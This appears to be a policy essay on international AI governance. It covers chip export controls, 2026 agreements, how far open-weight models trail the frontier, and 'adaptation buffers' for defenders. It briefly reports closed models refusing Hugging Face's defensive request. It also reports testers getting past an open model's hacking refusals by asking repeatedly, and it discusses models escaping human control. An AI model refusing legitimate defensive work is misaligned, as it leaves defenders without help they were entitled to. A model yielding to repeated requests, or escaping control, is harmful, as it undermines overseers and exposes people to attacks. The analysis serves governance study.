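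| Certification of countries | Each country's laws and how well it enforces them | A check on whether regulators know of every large data centre |
| Treaty with trade limits | Whatever the treaty restricts | A lot if it limits large training runs, almost nothing if it requires misuse filters |

If governments cooperated, they could therefore monitor a limit on the very largest training runs fairly soon, but not yet a limit on smaller runs, or any limit in a country that refused to admit inspectors.

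### Chip export controls and their cost

The United States already restricts chip sales to China. The most advanced NVIDIA chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is the H200, and Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times. For years, though, Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

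On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips by companies based in China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give such a company more than a set amount of computing power. If the data centre's operator won't identify its customers, the supplier is presumed to have known. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes.

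The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but only about four months to train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. The rule should slow the largest Chinese projects much more than the efficient ones.

Its legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department used to advise that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers.

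Slowing foreign developers with chip export controls leaves more time for safety work and reduces the pressure on American developers to hurry. But the controls give Chinese developers no reason to become safer, since DeepSeek would face the same restrictions even if it adopted every safeguard that Anthropic uses. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, let members trade with a non-member if they found that it fully complied with the treaty's rules and reported its data. A similar chip policy would give companies better access if they accepted inspections, but the United States would have to trust that the Chinese military would not also use the chips.

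Controls also make cooperation harder. China's premier, Li Qiang, warned in 2025 that such restrictions would turn AI into an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Cairns, 2025, *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*). China has ordered few H200 chips while it builds up its own chip industry. If that industry succeeds, the United States will lose its influence over Chinese developers and know much less about how many chips they have.

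The new rule may still help with monitoring. It requires data centres around the world to record who ultimately owns their customers, and Malaysia has said it will require its data centres to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. The Commerce Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Like certification, this holds a country responsible for what happens inside it, but the United States alone decides which countries pass, and the test has nothing to do with AI safety.

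### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No agreement binds both American and Chinese developers to a safety standard. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but are not on Canada's published list of signatories.

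Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to disclose known risks and to have a way of interrupting their models. They also supported independent tests for misuse and loss of control. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral signed. The call remains open to others.

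The United States and China have talked about AI without agreeing on limits. Before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, Bessent announced a US-China AI Dialogue and proposed that the two countries notify each other, but he did not specify what the notifications would cover. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026), Trump then ruled out negotiating limits on development, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

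The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding Bessent described would not affect how DeepSeek or OpenAI tests a civilian model.

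Four days later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global framework for managing AI risk within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, but neither can impose rules on a developer. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade Washington and Beijing to take part.

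## What to do when some developers stay outside

No treaty binds every country, so some developers will probably stay outside any minimum standard for years. How much that matters depends on the risk. Suppose a standard covers the developers behind 95% of all AI use, and the models outside it make harmful everyday errors four times as often as the models it covers. The outside models would then cause about 17% of the harm from such errors, so the standard would still have dealt with most of the problem.

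A developer's share of use is a very poor measure of the risk that its models will help someone make biological weapons or escape human control, because one model can be enough to cause the damage. Incomplete adoption is tolerable for these risks only if someone else can prevent or limit that damage.

### Whether careful leaders can defend everyone else

Some people think one unsafe developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* attributes a clear version of this view to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They assume that enough people will attempt an attack, that society cannot reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. They conclude that governments must keep dangerous models away from would-be attackers by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and requiring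 safeguards. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts the assumptions but thinks this plan would fail.

Others hope that careful developers can use their stronger models to protect everyone. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) suggests that frontier models could find and repair software flaws faster than weaker, widely available models can exploit them. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

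Defence by leaders works only if the leaders get a new ability first and everyone else installs the resulting protection in time. The leaders have usually got the ability first. *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* describes how about 50 partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software before attackers could. Repairs have been much slower. In November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

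Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that repairs take so long because technical staff often have to test that a fix won't crash their systems, and many fixes require taking a system offline. Most cyberattacks already use known flaws that the victim has not repaired.

A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built eight working attacks from them without human help. Weaker models can now do this too. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. Attackers can therefore exploit a flaw that defenders found first if the fix takes too long to reach users.

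The attack on Hugging Face fits neither view well, since the attacker was a model from OpenAI, one of the careful leaders. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* reports that Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but they refused because of their safeguards. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open GLM model instead. Leaders that want to defend others will have to give trusted defenders access to abilities they block for the public.

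### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Open-weight models are the hardest case for any plan that lets some developers stay outside. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, close accounts or withdraw the model. If the developer later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability, it can delete its own copy but not the ones other people have downloaded.

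Refusal training is one remaining safeguard, but users can often undo it easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals without undoing the training, by asking again a few times. The model was also very cheap, at about $1.19 for a long simulated attack, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, though Opus got further.

The weights of closed models can also become public. Meta's first Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers, as Bernardi and colleagues note. A law against publishing weights would therefore help only if developers also protected those weights from theft.

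Attackers are already using open models. According to CyberScoop, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre said their methods were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. This is some evidence for the defenders' view, at least for now. It also shows that many organisations still lack basic protection.

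### How far open models trail the frontier

In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measured how far open models trail closed ones. For each major open model, he took the date its weights became public and looked for the earliest closed model on sale with an equal or better score. He used one fixed version of a general ability index so that changes in the tests would not distort the comparison. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that most open models were two to six months behind at release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model as of 3 December, was 64 days behind.

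By 3 December that gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since. Defenders therefore face the shortest lag when a strong open model is released, and the lag grows by a day every day until the next one arrives.

The gap is longer for hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones. AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions but only four to six on public ones. One possible reason is that developers prepare their models for tests they can see.

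All these figures describe what a model can do on suitable hardware, which few people own. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that one recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. A hobbyist with a laptop couldn't run it, but a criminal group could rent the machines. Smaller models also catch up. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

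### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has adopted one safeguard that still partly works after a model's weights are published. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained on the full data.

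Moonshot gave up some performance, but not much. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3%, so removing the data cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. The test was based on recently discovered flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel, and the filtered model still solved four tasks out of five. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. An attacker who found Moonshot's filtered model too weak could use DeepSeek's instead.

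Filtering hacking material out of the training data is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. To restore the missing knowledge, a user would have to collect that material and train the model on it. That takes more skill and money than removing a refusal, though a well-funded group could manage it.

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a marginal-risk standard that uses the best existing model as its baseline, so each time OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot can release a more dangerous one too. The rule also covers only hacking, and Moonshot chose a safeguard that left the model's commercially valuable coding skills largely intact. Still, Moonshot has done more than most open-weight developers, and its example shows that a developer can withhold some of a model's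 abilities and still release the weights.

### Using the interval to prepare

Toner calls the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She prefers using this time to prepare over imposing permanent restrictions, because a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, gets cheaper every year and so is hard to keep out of everyone's reach. According to Bernardi and colleagues, GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A government can much more easily watch the few developers with the largest data centres, since training the very best model keeps getting more expensive.

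Nuclear weapons differ in this respect. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that controls on them were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. If a bomb needed less uranium every year, Toner writes, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

Bernardi and colleagues group preparations by the stage at which they interrupt an attack. For an attack on a power grid, police in several countries could agree to pursue the attackers, which would discourage some people from trying. Grid operators could use AI to find and repair flaws, so that fewer attempts succeed. They could also practise restarting the grid and make sure that hospitals have backup power, which would save lives even if an attack succeeded.

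Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how quickly owners repair their systems. Suppose a closed model shows a new hacking ability that threatens 9,000 systems, and open models reach the same ability six months later. If owners start immediately and repair 1,000 systems a month, they need nine months, so some systems remain exposed for three months after open models catch up. The table shows how the result changes with the lag and with early warning. A "system-month" is one system exposed for one month.

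| | Uncovered time | Systems exposed when the open model arrives | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models trail by 4 months | 5 months | 5,000 | 12,500 system-months |
| Open models trail by 6 months | 3 months | 3,000 | 4,500 system-months |
| Trail by 6 months, repairs begin 2 months early | 1 month | 1,000 | 500 system-months |

Cutting the lag from six months to four nearly triples the exposure, because more systems are exposed, and for longer. Two months of warning reduces exposure by almost 90%. Toner recommends gaining time both by delaying the release of open models with new dangerous abilities and by forecasting those abilities. Outside testing by leading developers can therefore help protect people from developers that do no testing, if the results reach defenders quickly.

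The example optimistically assumes that attackers cannot use the closed model during the first six months, which is doubtful given stolen accounts and resold access. It also assumes that every owner eventually makes the repair, but some systems stay broken for years. Even under these assumptions, if a new ability of this kind appeared every six months and owners could work on several repairs at once, there would be uncovered systems half of the time. Operators could reduce the harm by repairing systems in hospitals and power stations first.

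Toner does not claim the plan will definitely work. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, faster than institutions can respond. Someone could also discover a technique that makes existing open models much better at hacking. The buffer would then be close to zero, because the weights would already be on thousands of computers.

### Which risks preparation can cover

Preparation suits dangers that have to pass through something defenders control. For example, someone attacking a hospital's computers has to get into its network, and someone who wants to build a virus usually has to buy DNA or laboratory equipment.

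| Risk | What others can prepare | How complete adoption must be |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday errors | Checks by users | Most of the market is enough to prevent most of the harm |
| Hacking with known methods | Faster repairs, backups, recovery drills | Gaps are tolerable if repairs keep ahead of open models |
| Biological weapons | DNA screening, disease monitoring, protective equipment, vaccines | Nearly complete until these defences are in place |
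| Sudden loss of control | Very little that would be reliable | Complete among developers able to train such a model |

Biological defences take much longer than software repairs, and some of the time to prepare them has already passed. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that one of its models would give serious help with biological weapons. If open models trail by less than a year in biology, as in hacking, they have already caught up with that model. However, AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities, and the practical difficulty of making a weapon still gives some protection. DNA screening also depends on wide adoption, because a buyer needs only one supplier that does not check orders.

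The plan is least suitable for loss of control. Toner explicitly excludes this risk, because people have long experience of adapting to new weapons but none of facing machines more capable than themselves. There might also be no time for anyone else to prepare, because a model could escape from the first developer to build it, perhaps before release. Others could not rely on a stronger AI for defence if that AI were the one that had escaped.

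Bernardi and colleagues suggest preparations for a slower loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies gradually hand important decisions to AI. Laws could require human approval for some decisions, and agencies could remove an AI that was making harmful decisions. These measures work only while people can still understand the decisions and switch the system off.

To prevent a sudden loss of control, every developer that can build a sufficiently capable model has to be careful, but there may be few such developers. As long as the most capable models need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, governments can concentrate on the handful of companies that have them. That becomes harder each time a developer such as DeepSeek gets close to the frontier with far fewer chips.
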